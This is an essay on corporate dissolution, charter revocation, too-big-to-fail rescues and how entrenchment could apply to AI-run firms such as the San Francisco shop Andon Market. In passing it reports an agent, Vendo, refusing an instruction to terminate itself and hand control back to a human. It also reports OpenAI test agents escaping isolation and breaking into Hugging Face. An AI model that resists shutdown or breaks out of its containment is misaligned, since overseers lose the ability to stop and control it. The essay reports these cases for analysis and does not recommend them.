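# How organizations became hard to dissolve, and what AI-run firms could copy

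## What it takes to dissolve an organization

Dissolution is the legal ending of an organization. Once it takes effect, the organization may no longer trade and may only wind up its affairs, which means collecting its assets, paying its debts and distributing what is left. Owners dissolve small companies every day. Governments can also dissolve a company against its owners' wishes, but they rarely dissolve a large one.

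Organizations were hard to dissolve long before computers. Officials stopped using some of their powers, and some firms grew so large that their failure would hurt too many people. Governments protect companies they value, regulators come to favor the industries they oversee, and some founders choose legal forms that will outlast them. Entrenchment is any condition that makes an organization harder to dissolve than the written law suggests. Software agents now run a handful of real businesses, so the question of entrenchment applies to them too.

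### One bakery, from charter to winding up

Suppose two sisters open a bakery in Delaware, the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses. At first the bakery is just the two of them. They sign the lease, they owe the flour bill, and if one dies, the other has to sort things out with the heirs. Then they file a certificate of incorporation, or charter, which creates a new legal person once the state accepts it.

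Legal personality means the company itself can own the oven, sign the lease, sue and be sued. Limited liability means that if the company fails owing $200,000, its creditors can take the oven and the bank balance but not the sisters' houses (unless the sisters guaranteed the debt personally, as banks and landlords often require of a small firm). Perpetual existence means the company has no natural lifespan and carries on when its shares pass to heirs or buyers. The campaign group Free Speech For People describes limited liability and perpetual life as benefits that virtually every state grants on condition of good behaviour.

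Ending the bakery is easy if the sisters agree. Under the Delaware Code's *Dissolution generally; procedure* (2021), a majority of the board passes a resolution and the stockholders then vote on it. The company then files a certificate of dissolution, for which the state charged $204 in 2023, according to Nolo, a publisher of legal guides. People can generally go on suing the company for three years after it dissolves, so the sisters cannot escape a food-poisoning case by closing. A charter can set an end date, and under the Delaware Code the company then dissolves on that day without a vote, but few founders choose one.

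If the two equal owners of a joint venture company fall out, a court may have to step in. The Delaware Code allows the Court of Chancery, the state's court for company disputes, to dissolve such a company and appoint a trustee or receiver to wind it up.

The state can seek to dissolve an organization through the attorney general, its chief legal officer. The Delaware Code's *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings* (2023) lets the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to revoke a corporation's charter for "abuse, misuse or nonuse" of its powers, though a case for nonuse can't be brought until two years after incorporation. A parallel rule covers abuse and misuse by a limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible form whose owners are called members. Private parties can sometimes start the process. If a corporation ignores a writ of mandamus, a type of court order, for 30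 days, the Delaware Code's *Failure of corporation to obey writ of mandamus* (2023) allows a party to that case to notify the attorney general, who must then act.

Creditors usually cannot dissolve a debtor directly. They can push it into bankruptcy, but that leaves the legal person in existence, as do several other events that look like the end of a company from outside.

| Event | Who can start it | What becomes of the bakery company |
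|---|---|---|
| Dissolution | The owners by vote; an owner or the attorney general through a court; a legislature, for a body that it created by statute | It stops trading, settles its debts and ends |
| Bankruptcy reorganization | The company or its creditors, in a bankruptcy court | It keeps trading while it renegotiates its debts |
| Loss of a licence | The regulator that issued the licence | It may not sell food, but it still owns the oven and could open a bookshop |
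| Break-up | A competition authority through a court, or a legislature | It splits into separate companies, each with its own life |
| Nationalization | A legislature, or a government acting under a statute | The same company continues with the state as owner |
| Change of management | The board or the owners; in some industries a regulator | The same company continues under new managers |

Even after a bankruptcy trustee sells everything a company owns, the company stays on the register as an empty shell until someone dissolves it. The last row of the table matters most for firms run by software. Switching off an AI agent that manages a company changes only the management. The company keeps its bank account and contracts, and the owner can install another agent the same day.

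### Four questions

A vote and a small fee are enough to end the bakery. How far another organization is from that condition depends on four questions:

1. Does anyone hold the power to dissolve it?
2. Would they use it?
3. What would outsiders lose?
4. Would the activity stop?

An organization can find protection at any one of them.

Sometimes almost no one has the power to dissolve an organization. A nonstock corporation, a form common among charities and clubs, has members instead of stockholders, and it may have no members with a right to vote. In that case, under the Delaware rule reproduced by FindLaw, only a majority of the governing body can authorize dissolution. The Delaware Code also provides that having no members at all does not dissolve the corporation. Since no owner outside the governing body can vote to end the organization, the only outsiders who might end it are the attorney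 general and the courts.

Officials may have the power to dissolve an organization and not use it. Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024), a law-school teaching text, describes charter revocation as a rare remedy for crimes that are "severe and continual". Its example is Backpage, a classified-advertising site that repeatedly ran advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation. Delaware's court cancelled the site's companies in November 2018, seven months after federal agents seized the site. A company that commits milder offences and is still operating is much less likely to be dissolved.

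The harm that dissolving a firm would do to outsiders can protect it, even when everyone agrees it has behaved badly. Suppose a company has cheated insurers for years but runs the only dialysis clinic in a rural county. An attorney general could ask a court to dissolve it, but the patients need treatment three times a week, and the insurers can wait for their money. Almost any attorney general would rather seek a fine and a new manager.

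Finally, a legal person can be dissolved while its business continues. In 1890 Nebraska's supreme court dissolved a distilling company that served a national whisky trust, citing "abuse of the corporate franchise" (quoted in Open Casebook). The trust reorganized as an Illinois corporation that year and kept distilling. A new organization that takes over a dissolved one's assets and activity is called a successor entity. The sisters could create one just as easily by closing on Friday and selling the oven to a new company on Monday.

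The answers affect one another. The attorney general hesitates because of the dialysis clinic's patients, so the answer to the third question often settles the second. The answer to the fourth can make the other three irrelevant, because an official who expects a successor organization to appear within a week has little reason to spend years in court.

### How much of a firm AI can run

An AI-run firm is an organization in which AI makes the operating decisions, whatever titles the humans in it hold. Firms become AI-run gradually, and the bakery can go through every stage.

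At the lowest degree, AI does most of the work under human direction, so the firm is heavily automated but not yet AI-run. At the bakery, an agent orders flour, drafts the rota and answers customers, while the sisters decide what to bake, what to charge and whether to open a second shop.

The middle degree begins when the sisters keep their titles but only approve what the agent decides. They may read each proposal at first and later just click through a list of forty. The bakery is then AI-run, although none of its filings with the state have changed. The sisters might struggle to name the month it happened, and outsiders would find it even harder.

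At the highest degree, no human manages the firm, though people may still own its shares or do manual work such as kneading dough. Ordinary corporate law is an obstacle to such firms because Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. A proposal in Argentina would allow them, as would a draft Delaware bill described in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

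These degrees matter for dissolution because governments mostly control companies through an accountable human, an identifiable person with real control over the firm and legal responsibility for what it does. In the middle degree, the person who is legally responsible doesn't have real control. A court could jail the sister whose title is president, and the bakery would still open the next morning with the same prices and suppliers.

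### Andon Market

The best-documented example so far is a gift shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened Andon Market on Union Street on April 10, 2026, and put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 model, in charge. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave Luna a debit card and told it to turn a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Luna found the contractors, interviewed and hired the staff, and chose the stock.

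The shop lost $13,000 in roughly its first two weeks. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, bought far too many candles, and muddled the staff schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days. In April Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU, a local television station, that this was unlikely. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that the shop had made no profit by mid-August. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, found that it was still losing money in September, though its staff were content. The shop was still open in November.

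Accounts differ on how much of this is Luna's doing. The shop's website has called the shop ["AI-owned"](Andon Market) and given Luna the title of owner.

In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna accepted the label of de facto chief executive, with a board of advisers at Andon Labs. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post under Luna's name, lists dozens of daily decisions on orders, prices and schedules that no human approved beforehand. It also says Luna turns to the "Board" when a tool breaks or it faces a strategic question. Petersson went further at a conference in June, saying that AI agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

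Software cannot own a shop under American law, so the founders signed the lease, which totals $270,000 over its term. Andon Labs formally employs every worker, with guaranteed pay.

AI runs Andon Market's daily trade, but humans still step in on serious matters, as they did in the shop's first dismissal, in August. One employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but lost track of it and kept issuing warnings and arranging training. As Stan recounts, Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and humans at the lab reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Left alone again, Luna proposed a replacement who had missed the first interview, according to *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026).

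The shop has no protection from closure on any of the four questions. Its backers can close it at any time, and they have a financial reason to. Only a few employees, a landlord and some local suppliers would lose money if they did. Andon Labs could put the same agent in another shop, but it would have to pay for that shop.

One incident at the company suggests that an agent might itself resist being shut down. When a Fortune employee asked Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, to terminate itself and return control to a human, it refused. Lichtenberg reports that staff had spent the session trying to trick Vendo, including with a forged hotel letter, so it may have been right to refuse a stranger's order. An agent that resisted its own operator would be more worrying, but Andon Labs could switch Vendo off without its consent.

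Other trials have had mixed results on how soon such firms could cover their own costs. Andon Labs admitted in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help. By the end of that year, the best models could run a vending machine profitably, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's account. Another startup, Skyfall AI, bought three businesses and has an agent running them. In November, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that monthly revenue had risen 127.7% at one business and was still 3% below its level at purchase at another.

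Starting a business from nothing is harder. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each founded five online businesses, with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 businesses lost money, about $2,700 in total, and together they made only 12 sales. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent little, though it sold nothing. The trial lasted only 77 hours (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*), which is too short to show whether any of the businesses could have become a going concern. Profit makes a firm harder to dissolve because a firm that loses money needs a backer, who can end it by ceasing to pay.

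### The companies that make the models

Andon Labs runs Andon Market, and Anthropic develops Claude, the model behind Luna. Closing the shop would not affect Claude, but closing Anthropic could disrupt every business that relies on the model. Dissolving an AI-run firm is therefore a separate problem from dissolving an AI developer, and humans currently manage the large developers.

They may not stay that way. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If executives at a developer came to approve research plans and budgets that they had no time to check, the company would become AI-run without any legal filing. It would also lose a check that no statute provides, which is its dependence on its employees. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reversed itself within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The threat worked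 because the company could not operate without them.

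## Charter revocation and why it fell out of use

Almost every state, like Delaware, lets its attorney general seek to revoke a company's charter. The power comes from a time when legislatures granted each charter separately, as a favor, and expected something in return.

### One charter at a time

Investors who wanted to build a toll bridge in the 1790s had to petition their state legislature to pass a statute for that one company. These statutes capped the company's capital, listed its permitted activities, and set the number and duties of its directors (Hall, 2026, *Quo Warranto in the Aftermath of Loper Bright*). By 1800, legislatures had created only about 300 corporations in the whole country. Noonan (2012) writes in *The Case for a Federal Corporate Charter Revocation Penalty* that most early business corporations met a narrow public need, and that legislatures offered limited liability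 to draw private money into bridges and canals.

Many charters also expired. Congress chartered the first Bank of the United States for twenty years in 1791 and let the charter lapse in 1811, when the Senate tied and the vice president voted against renewal. When a charter expires, the company has to win a new vote to continue, and nobody has to prove that it did anything wrong. This is one reason to consider time limits for AI-run firms.

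A legislature could also revoke a charter before it expired. Pennsylvania repealed the charter of the Bank of North America in 1785, after opponents accused the bank of gathering too much wealth and influence. The bank kept operating under an older charter from Congress and obtained another from Delaware. In 1787 Pennsylvania chartered it again, for fourteen years.

The Supreme Court limited state legislatures' power to change charters in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819). New Hampshire had tried to put the college under state control by rewriting its charter, which George III had issued in 1769. Chief Justice John Marshall held that a charter is a contract and that the Constitution forbids a state to impair it. Justice Joseph Story noted that a legislature could avoid this limit by reserving, when it granted a charter, the power to change it later.

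States responded by reserving the power to revoke charters. Pennsylvania's constitution of 1838 limited bank charters to twenty years. It also required each one to include a clause letting the legislature "alter, revoke, or annul" the charter whenever legislators thought it injurious to citizens, as long as they did the owners no injustice. An amendment in 1857 extended the reserved power to every new charter.

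*Dartmouth* stopped legislatures from rewriting a charter on their own, but a court could still revoke the charter of a corporation that had misused it. The justices had acknowledged this power four years earlier in *Terrett v. Taylor*, and for more than a century attorneys general kept asking courts to use it. Hall therefore goes too far in presenting *Dartmouth* as an attempt to annul the states' power to revoke charters.

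### A margarine maker in court

Governments revoked charters through quo warranto, Latin for "by what authority". English kings used this court action to make people prove their right to an office or privilege, and in 1683 Charles II used it to seize the charter of the City of London. American states later used it against business corporations. Ohio's case against the Capital City Dairy Company, a margarine maker that lost its charter in 1900, followed all the usual steps.

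The attorney general sues in the name of the state to revoke a charter. In most states nobody else can, a rule Hall traces to Henry VIII. Wisconsin lets a private person sue if the attorney general refuses. Michigan can require citizens who ask for a case to cover the state's costs, which must deter most of them.

The attorney general then has to prove nonuse or misuse. Nonuse means failing to do what the company was chartered to do, such as laying railroad track by a promised date. Misuse means breaking the law or exceeding the powers in the charter. Capital City Dairy, for example, had dyed its margarine to look like butter, labeled it unclearly and turned away state inspectors. The state doesn't always have to prove bad intent. In 1901 Ohio's supreme court revoked a savings company's charter over illegal certificates, regardless of whether the company had meant to defraud anyone.

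Capital City Dairy argued that Ohio should have brought a criminal case, where the punishment would have been a fine. The judges replied that a small fine would not deter a company "possessed of ample means and conducting a large business".

If the state wins, the court enters a judgment of ouster, which either ends the corporation or bars it from a particular activity. In 1936, for example, an Ohio court told an optical company to stop practicing optometry but let it keep trading. States differ on how much choice judges have. Ohio's supreme court held in 1988 that it had to dissolve a corporation whose founders had forged signatures on its incorporation papers, while Oregon's had decided in 1947 that dissolution was optional.

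Capital City Dairy suffered a full ouster because the judges found its violations "persistent, defiant, and flagrant". Trustees then wound up the business.

A company's business can continue while the company is being wound up. Rubert Hermanos owned 12,188 acres in Puerto Rico, where the law limited agricultural corporations to 500. The island's supreme court ordered the company's dissolution and appointed a receiver to run the business until the final settlement. The US Supreme Court upheld the order in 1942, although nobody had shown that the extra land hurt any particular person.

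### The trusts move to New Jersey

The most famous cases involved much larger businesses. In 1887 the owners of about seventeen sugar refineries handed their shares to a board of trustees and took certificates in exchange. The refineries remained legally separate companies, but the trustees ran them as one business. People called this arrangement a trust, and oil refiners and whisky distillers had trusts too.

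New York's attorney general sued one member of the sugar trust, the North River Sugar Refining Company, and the state's highest court dissolved the company in 1890. Judge Francis Finch reasoned that it had surrendered control to outsiders, which its charter did not permit, and had helped create a monopoly that harmed the public. Hall quotes Finch's remark that the state "which created, asks us to destroy" to show how boldly courts of the period treated corporations. But Finch also urged caution, going on to say that a court needed "clear and abundant reason" to destroy a company because so much property and business depended on it.

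The judgment had little effect on the sugar business. In January 1891 the trust's owners moved the refineries into a new company, American Sugar Refining, incorporated in New Jersey. That state had allowed corporations to own shares in other corporations since 1889, so a combination that was an abuse of a corporate charter in New York was an ordinary use of one there.

American Sugar soon controlled nearly all sugar refining in the country, and the federal government sued. In *United States v. E. C. Knight* (1895), the Supreme Court refused to undo the company's latest purchases because it held that policing manufacturing was up to the states. But only New Jersey could revoke American Sugar's charter, and in 1901, by Noonan's figures, 60% of New Jersey's revenue came from corporate filing fees and taxes.

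The whisky trust became an Illinois corporation after its defeat in Nebraska. Illinois's supreme court ousted that corporation in 1895, and the investors formed another.

Standard Oil of Ohio kept its charter after the state won its case against the company, though many people remember the case as a dissolution. Attorney General David Watson sued in 1890 over an agreement that had placed nearly all the company's shares with nine trustees. The company argued that its shareholders had signed the agreement and the company itself had not. In 1892 the state's supreme court rejected that argument and treated the shareholders' act as the company's own. But Watson had sued too late to revoke the charter, because Ohio law set a five-year limit on such actions, so the court only ordered the company to leave the trust.

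The trustees announced that they would wind up the trust but took years to do it, and they kept control of the member companies while they did. In 1899 they transferred the shares to Standard Oil of New Jersey. The oil business stayed intact until 1911, when the US Supreme Court broke it up under federal antitrust law.

### States compete for charters

New Jersey could incorporate the trusts because legislatures no longer granted charters as individual favors. During the nineteenth century, states passed general incorporation laws, which gave a charter to anyone who filed the right papers. Supporters saw these laws as a way to stop legislators from rewarding their friends with charters.

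The first general laws were still strict. Massachusetts limited a corporation's capital to $1 million and made it name a single, specific purpose. Then states began to compete for the fees. They offered charters for any lawful purpose, removed the limits on capital and stopped requiring directors to live in the state. Noonan reports that within ten years of loosening its law in 1891, New Jersey was home to 95% of the nation's large corporations and was nicknamed "the traitor state". New Jersey tightened its rules in 1913, and the business went to Delaware. By 2010 Delaware was collecting more than $750 million a year from corporate licenses.

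Competition gave officials in the chartering states a reason to leave large companies alone, and also left them fewer grounds for accusing a company. A bridge company that opened a bank in 1820 had plainly exceeded its charter, but a modern charter allows a company to run both. Noonan cites a survey of all fifty states' incorporation statutes, which found that none required a company to obey other laws in order to remain incorporated. Attorneys general can still argue that repeated crime is a misuse of corporate powers. A Delaware judge accepted that argument in 1959, in a case about a small club that served alcohol at prohibited times.

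### Who loses a charter now

States still dissolve many corporations every year, nearly always over paperwork. If a Delaware corporation fails to pay its franchise tax for a year, its charter becomes void, and the owners can usually revive it by filing a certificate and paying what they owe. No one examines how the company behaved. Officials occasionally use such lapses to get rid of a company they dislike for other reasons. In the 1990s, Florida revoked the charters of brokerages that had cheated investors out of $81 million, but it cited their failure to make required filings. Large companies have lawyers who file on time, so this method works only against small ones.

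Revocation for misconduct is much rarer. Noonan searched the Delaware record in 2012 and found that the most recent attempts dated from the 1950s and all concerned small nonprofit groups. The state's 2018 case against Backpage was therefore unusual.

In 1998 New York's attorney general, Dennis Vacco, took action against two nonprofit corporations that cigarette makers had set up, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute. He accused them of spreading misleading science about smoking. Noonan writes that Vacco "very nearly" revoked their charters. The Council closed under a settlement with Vacco, and the Institute closed as part of the national agreement between the states and the industry, but the cigarette makers kept their own charters.

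The same year, a coalition of citizens' groups asked California's attorney general, Dan Lungren, to revoke the charter of Union Oil of California (Unocal) over pollution and alleged complicity in human rights abuses in Burma and Afghanistan. Robert Benson, the law professor who led the effort, asked why a state that takes away the licenses of hundreds of doctors and lawyers every year could not do the same to a corporation. Lungren rejected the petition within days. Because only he could bring the case, no judge considered the evidence.

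In 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group chartered in New York in 1871. She accused its leaders of spending the group's money on themselves and asked the court to dissolve it. In March 2022 Justice Joel Cohen dismissed the request for dissolution but let most of the rest of the case continue. He reasoned that the alleged wrongs had hurt the NRA's members and donors more than the public, that narrower remedies were available, and that dissolution could interfere with the members' rights of speech and assembly. That last concern has a basis, since officials have at times used revocation against civil-society groups because of their views. In 2024 a jury held the NRA's former chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, liable for more than $4 million.

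The James case is a useful test because the usual political explanation doesn't apply. James was an elected official who wanted dissolution, had a statute that provided for it, and faced an organization that could not escape by moving while the suit was pending. She lost because Cohen considered dissolution too severe a remedy, and his reasoning is close to Finch's in 1890.

### Why officials stopped

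Dissolving a company can hurt people who did nothing wrong. Hall concedes that some past dissolutions closed factories and put employees out of work, and that investors hesitated to restart the businesses. This harm is a good reason for restraint, but it can't by itself explain why charter revocation declined. Finch had the same worry in 1890 and dissolved the company anyway, and the receiver in Puerto Rico kept a sugar business going. The worry probably matters more today because companies are much bigger.

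Officials also gained other remedies. Hall dates the decline of quo warranto to the 1930s and 1940s, when the Supreme Court accepted much broader federal regulation of business. Federal agencies can now fine a company, order refunds and forbid a practice. Volkswagen settled for nearly $15 billion in 2016 after fitting its cars with software to cheat emissions tests.

It is harder to say whether fines work as well as the threat of dissolution. Noonan's main example is the oil company BP, which paid a $50 million criminal fine after an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed fifteen people in 2005. Corroded BP pipelines then spilled oil in Alaska in 2006, and another burst in 2009 while the company was still on criminal probation. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, killing eleven workers. The early fines clearly did not change BP's conduct enough. But the Deepwater Horizon explosion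 cost BP about $65 billion by Hall's figure, most of which it paid after Noonan wrote, and a company can hardly treat that as a routine expense.

A company can also reincorporate elsewhere, and I expect this to matter most to an attorney general deciding whether to start a case against a large company. BP's main American subsidiary was chartered in Maryland, while the deaths and spills happened in Texas, Alaska and the Gulf of Mexico. Noonan argues that if Maryland had tried to revoke the charter, the company would have reincorporated in a friendlier state and Maryland would have lost the revenue. Texas could have barred the company from doing business there, but that would have shut down refineries in the state.

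The timing fits this explanation for the largest firms. The trusts left for New Jersey in the 1890s, decades before federal regulation took over, while Ohio kept dissolving local companies that had no better state to move to. But a company can't always escape so easily. The sugar trust had time to move because New York had sued only one of its refineries. If a court freezes a company's assets at the start of a case, the owners have little to take to another state.

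### Proposals to revive it

Some legislators have tried to require charter revocation for corporate misconduct. In 1994 Kentucky's senate passed a bill to revoke the charter of any company whose employees bribed public officials, and in 2003 a California senator proposed a "three strikes" law for corporations. Neither bill became law.

Noonan wanted Congress to act instead, because a company could not escape a federal penalty by moving to a friendlier state. A corporation with two convictions for serious crimes would face charter revocation on a third within ten years, unless it could show that its offenses were relatively mild. Only crimes that were both harmful and immoral would count, so mislabeling a cosmetic would not. A court-appointed manager would sell the assets in working units, such as an oil refinery with its pipelines, so that most employees kept their jobs. For five to ten years,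 the former directors could not form a majority on another company's board, and the former senior officers could not work together.

This is the most complete answer yet to the successor problem, but it has gaps. Noonan would bar every state from issuing the convicted company a new charter, then wait for the old one to expire. Modern charters generally don't expire, so Congress would have to end the charter directly. The proposal also divides the proceeds among the costs of the sale, laid-off workers and shareholders without mentioning creditors, who normally come before shareholders. If creditors came last, banks might stop lending to any company after its second conviction, and it could fail before a third.

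Prosecutors could also avoid the penalty by settling without a conviction, as they did with BP over its manipulation of the propane market. A ban on former officers working together would do little to an AI-run firm, because a new owner could install the same software.

Federal courts already have a weaker version of charter revocation. Under the sentencing guidelines, a judge can fine an organization everything it owns if it exists mainly to commit crimes. The fine leaves the organization without assets, but it still legally exists, and judges have almost never imposed such a fine.

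Hall's argument for reviving quo warranto starts from *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Hall expects the decision to weaken federal regulation and reads it as a sign that the Court wants to return power to the states, which could then use quo warranto again.

The second half of the argument is weak. *Loper Bright* moved power from federal agencies to federal judges, but state attorneys general could already seek revocation under the same statutes without an agency's permission. Hall is more persuasive that states need revocation. If federal agencies lose cases that they used to win, states will have to deal with more corporate wrongdoing themselves. An attorney general would still have to explain to voters why a large employer should close, and risk it reopening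 in another state. Hall mentions the sugar trusts' move to New Jersey but offers no way to prevent similar moves.

### California sues OpenAI

California had a chance to seek a drastic remedy in November 2026, when it sued OpenAI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the company has strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

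Bonta relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about harm to a whole community. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the remedies as orders to stop the unlawful practices and remove the nuisance, penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, restitution, and the surrender of profits from the violations, but does not list dissolution.

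The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would owe a combined $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation, which could make the total far larger because OpenAI has so many users.

Bonta would be poorly placed to seek dissolution anyway, because both defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, have Delaware charters. California could at most try to exclude them from the state. Delaware's justice department approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring in 2025 and has since served the company with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). A subpoena is a very early step, though, and Delaware has never revoked the charter of a company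 of OpenAI's size for abuse.

Even so, the court orders that Bonta wants could stop an activity, which the trust judgments did not do. New York dissolved a sugar company, but the refining continued. A judge could leave OpenAI intact and forbid it to test dangerous models without proper isolation, though this would work only if someone outside OpenAI could check whether it had obeyed.

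## Too big to fail and too big to prosecute

Justice Cohen refused to dissolve the NRA partly because doing so could have interfered with its members' rights. The collapse of a large bank or car maker can harm lenders, suppliers and customers across the country. People call a firm too big to fail when they expect the government to spend public money to prevent this. Fear of similar harm can stop prosecutors from charging a large firm with a crime.

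### The implicit guarantee

Part of the interest on any loan covers the risk that the borrower will not repay. Suppose a bank owes $100 billion and has a 2% chance of defaulting each year, and its lenders would lose half their money in a default. On average, they would lose 1% of the debt each year (2% of 50%), so a fair charge for the risk is $1 billion a year.

If the lenders expect the government to repay them in full in 60% of defaults, they lose money only in the other 40%, and the fair charge falls to 0.4%, or $400 million. The bank saves $600 million a year even though no official has promised anything. Economists call the lenders' belief an implicit guarantee. The fair charge is d × L × (1 − r), where d is the yearly chance of default, L is the share of the debt that lenders lose in a default without a rescue, and r is the chance of a rescue if the bank defaults.

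Taxpayers provide the $600 million, which is a yearly average. In most years they pay nothing, but each year there is a 1.2% chance (60% of 2%) that they will have to pay $50 billion. No government budget lists this expected cost.

If a government tries to end the subsidy by announcing that it will never rescue the bank, lenders have little reason to believe it. Suppose the bank's collapse would cost the rest of the economy $300 billion. A finance minister who has sworn not to spend $50 billion on a rescue will be tempted to spend it anyway. Lenders can predict this years ahead, so they will believe a refusal only if the collapse would do less damage. The American Action Forum's *Reconsidering Too Big to Fail* treats the problem as a rational response by lenders to expectations that government policy has created.

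Cheap debt also helps the bank grow, because the bank can undercut a smaller rival that pays the full 1.0%. As it takes the rival's customers, a rescue becomes more likely. The bank can also take more risk. If it doubles its yearly chance of default to 4%, lenders with no hope of rescue would charge an extra 1.0%, but lenders who expect rescue in 60% of defaults would charge only an extra 0.4%. Economists call this incentive to take more risk moral hazard.

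### Continental Illinois

Continental Illinois, in Chicago, was the seventh-largest bank in the United States in 1984. It had bought about $1 billion of loans, mostly to oil and gas businesses, from an Oklahoma bank that failed in 1982, and many of the borrowers never repaid. Most of its funding came from large depositors, many of them foreign, whose balances far exceeded the $100,000 federal insurance limit. In May 1984 rumors of bankruptcy spread, and these depositors withdrew billions of dollars within days.

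The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) promised to protect every depositor and general creditor, whatever the amount. It then took over the bank's worst loans and 80% of the parent company's shares, and replaced the top managers. The bank stayed open, and BankAmerica bought it ten years later.

Regulators defended the rescue by pointing to about 2,300 smaller banks that had money in Continental, including 66 that had placed more than their entire capital there. Nobody had time in May to calculate how many of those banks would fail. Congressional staff later estimated that only 27 would have become insolvent even if Continental's creditors had lost 60 cents on the dollar. Officials who must decide overnight will usually assume the worse outcome, which benefits a firm whose connections are hard to trace.

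That September the chief regulator of national banks acknowledged to Congress that the government would not let any of the eleven largest banks fail. Representative Stewart McKinney replied that the country had a new kind of bank, called too big to fail, "and it is a wonderful bank". The economists Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found that shares of the banks newspapers named as protected rose about 1.3% on average, while shares of banks not named fell.

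### Lehman Brothers and the car makers

In March 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, an investment bank close to failing. Six months later, lenders to Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, could reasonably expect the Fed to help Lehman too, but it did not. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on September 15 with $639 billion in assets, the largest bankruptcy in American history. Officials said the Fed could not legally lend to Lehman because the bank lacked adequate collateral. The economist Laurence Ball later examined Lehman's accounts and concluded that its collateral was adequate.

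The next day a money-market fund that held Lehman debt announced that its shares, which savers treated as cash, were worth 97 cents on the dollar. Investors rushed to withdraw from similar funds, and the Fed agreed to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Within weeks the Treasury had guaranteed money-market funds, the FDIC had guaranteed new bank debt, and Congress had authorized $700 billion for rescues. Lehman's lenders learned that a rescue was not certain, but the panic that followed persuaded officials to rescue almost everyone else.

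General Motors and Chrysler were running out of cash in late 2008. When the Senate blocked a loan, President George W. Bush lent them $17.4 billion from the bank bailout fund, and in 2009 the Obama administration financed both companies through bankruptcy. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht attributes the rescue to the number of jobs at stake and to Michigan's importance in elections.

In the General Motors rescue, a new company bought the better factories and brands after forty days in court and went on making the same cars. The original corporation, renamed Motors Liquidation Company, kept the unwanted plants and most of the debts, and dissolved in 2011.

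| Firm | What the government did | Lenders | Shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | Guaranteed all creditors and took 80% of the shares | Repaid in full | Lost almost everything |
| Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Let it go bankrupt | Waited years and recovered part of their money | Lost everything |
| AIG, 2008 | Lent it money in return for 79.9% of the company | Repaid in full | Kept a small stake |
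| General Motors, 2009 | Financed its bankruptcy and took about 61% of the new company | Bondholders received 10% of the new company, plus rights to buy more | Lost everything |

Shareholders did badly in all four cases, so owners can't count on a rescue to protect their money. General Motors' bondholders also lost heavily, even though the government saved the business. A government can keep a firm running without repaying its lenders, so the prospect of a rescue lowers a firm's borrowing costs only if lenders expect to be repaid.

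### How much the guarantee is worth

Economists cannot observe what lenders believe, so they compare the interest that different firms pay. In *End of Market Discipline*, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton studied bonds traded in the United States between 1990 and 2012 and found that the largest financial firms paid about 0.3 percentage points less in annual interest than their risk would justify, and more than one percentage point less in 2009.

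Big firms may borrow cheaply for reasons unrelated to a government rescue, such as being better diversified. The three economists therefore looked at other industries and found that being very large did not weaken the link between a firm's risk and its interest rate. They also compared two bonds from the same bank, one with an explicit government guarantee and one without. Since the same bank issued both, the difference in price shows how much investors trust the government's unspoken promise to rescue it.

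Forssbæck and Nielsen tested for moral hazard in 123 American bank holding companies from 2004 to 2013. Lenders generally charged riskier banks more, but the added charge for risk was smaller where a bailout was more likely. The economists no longer found this bailout effect when they left out the largest banks.

Estimates of the subsidy to large American banks vary widely. In 2014 the International Monetary Fund put it at between $15 billion and $70 billion a year for 2011–12.

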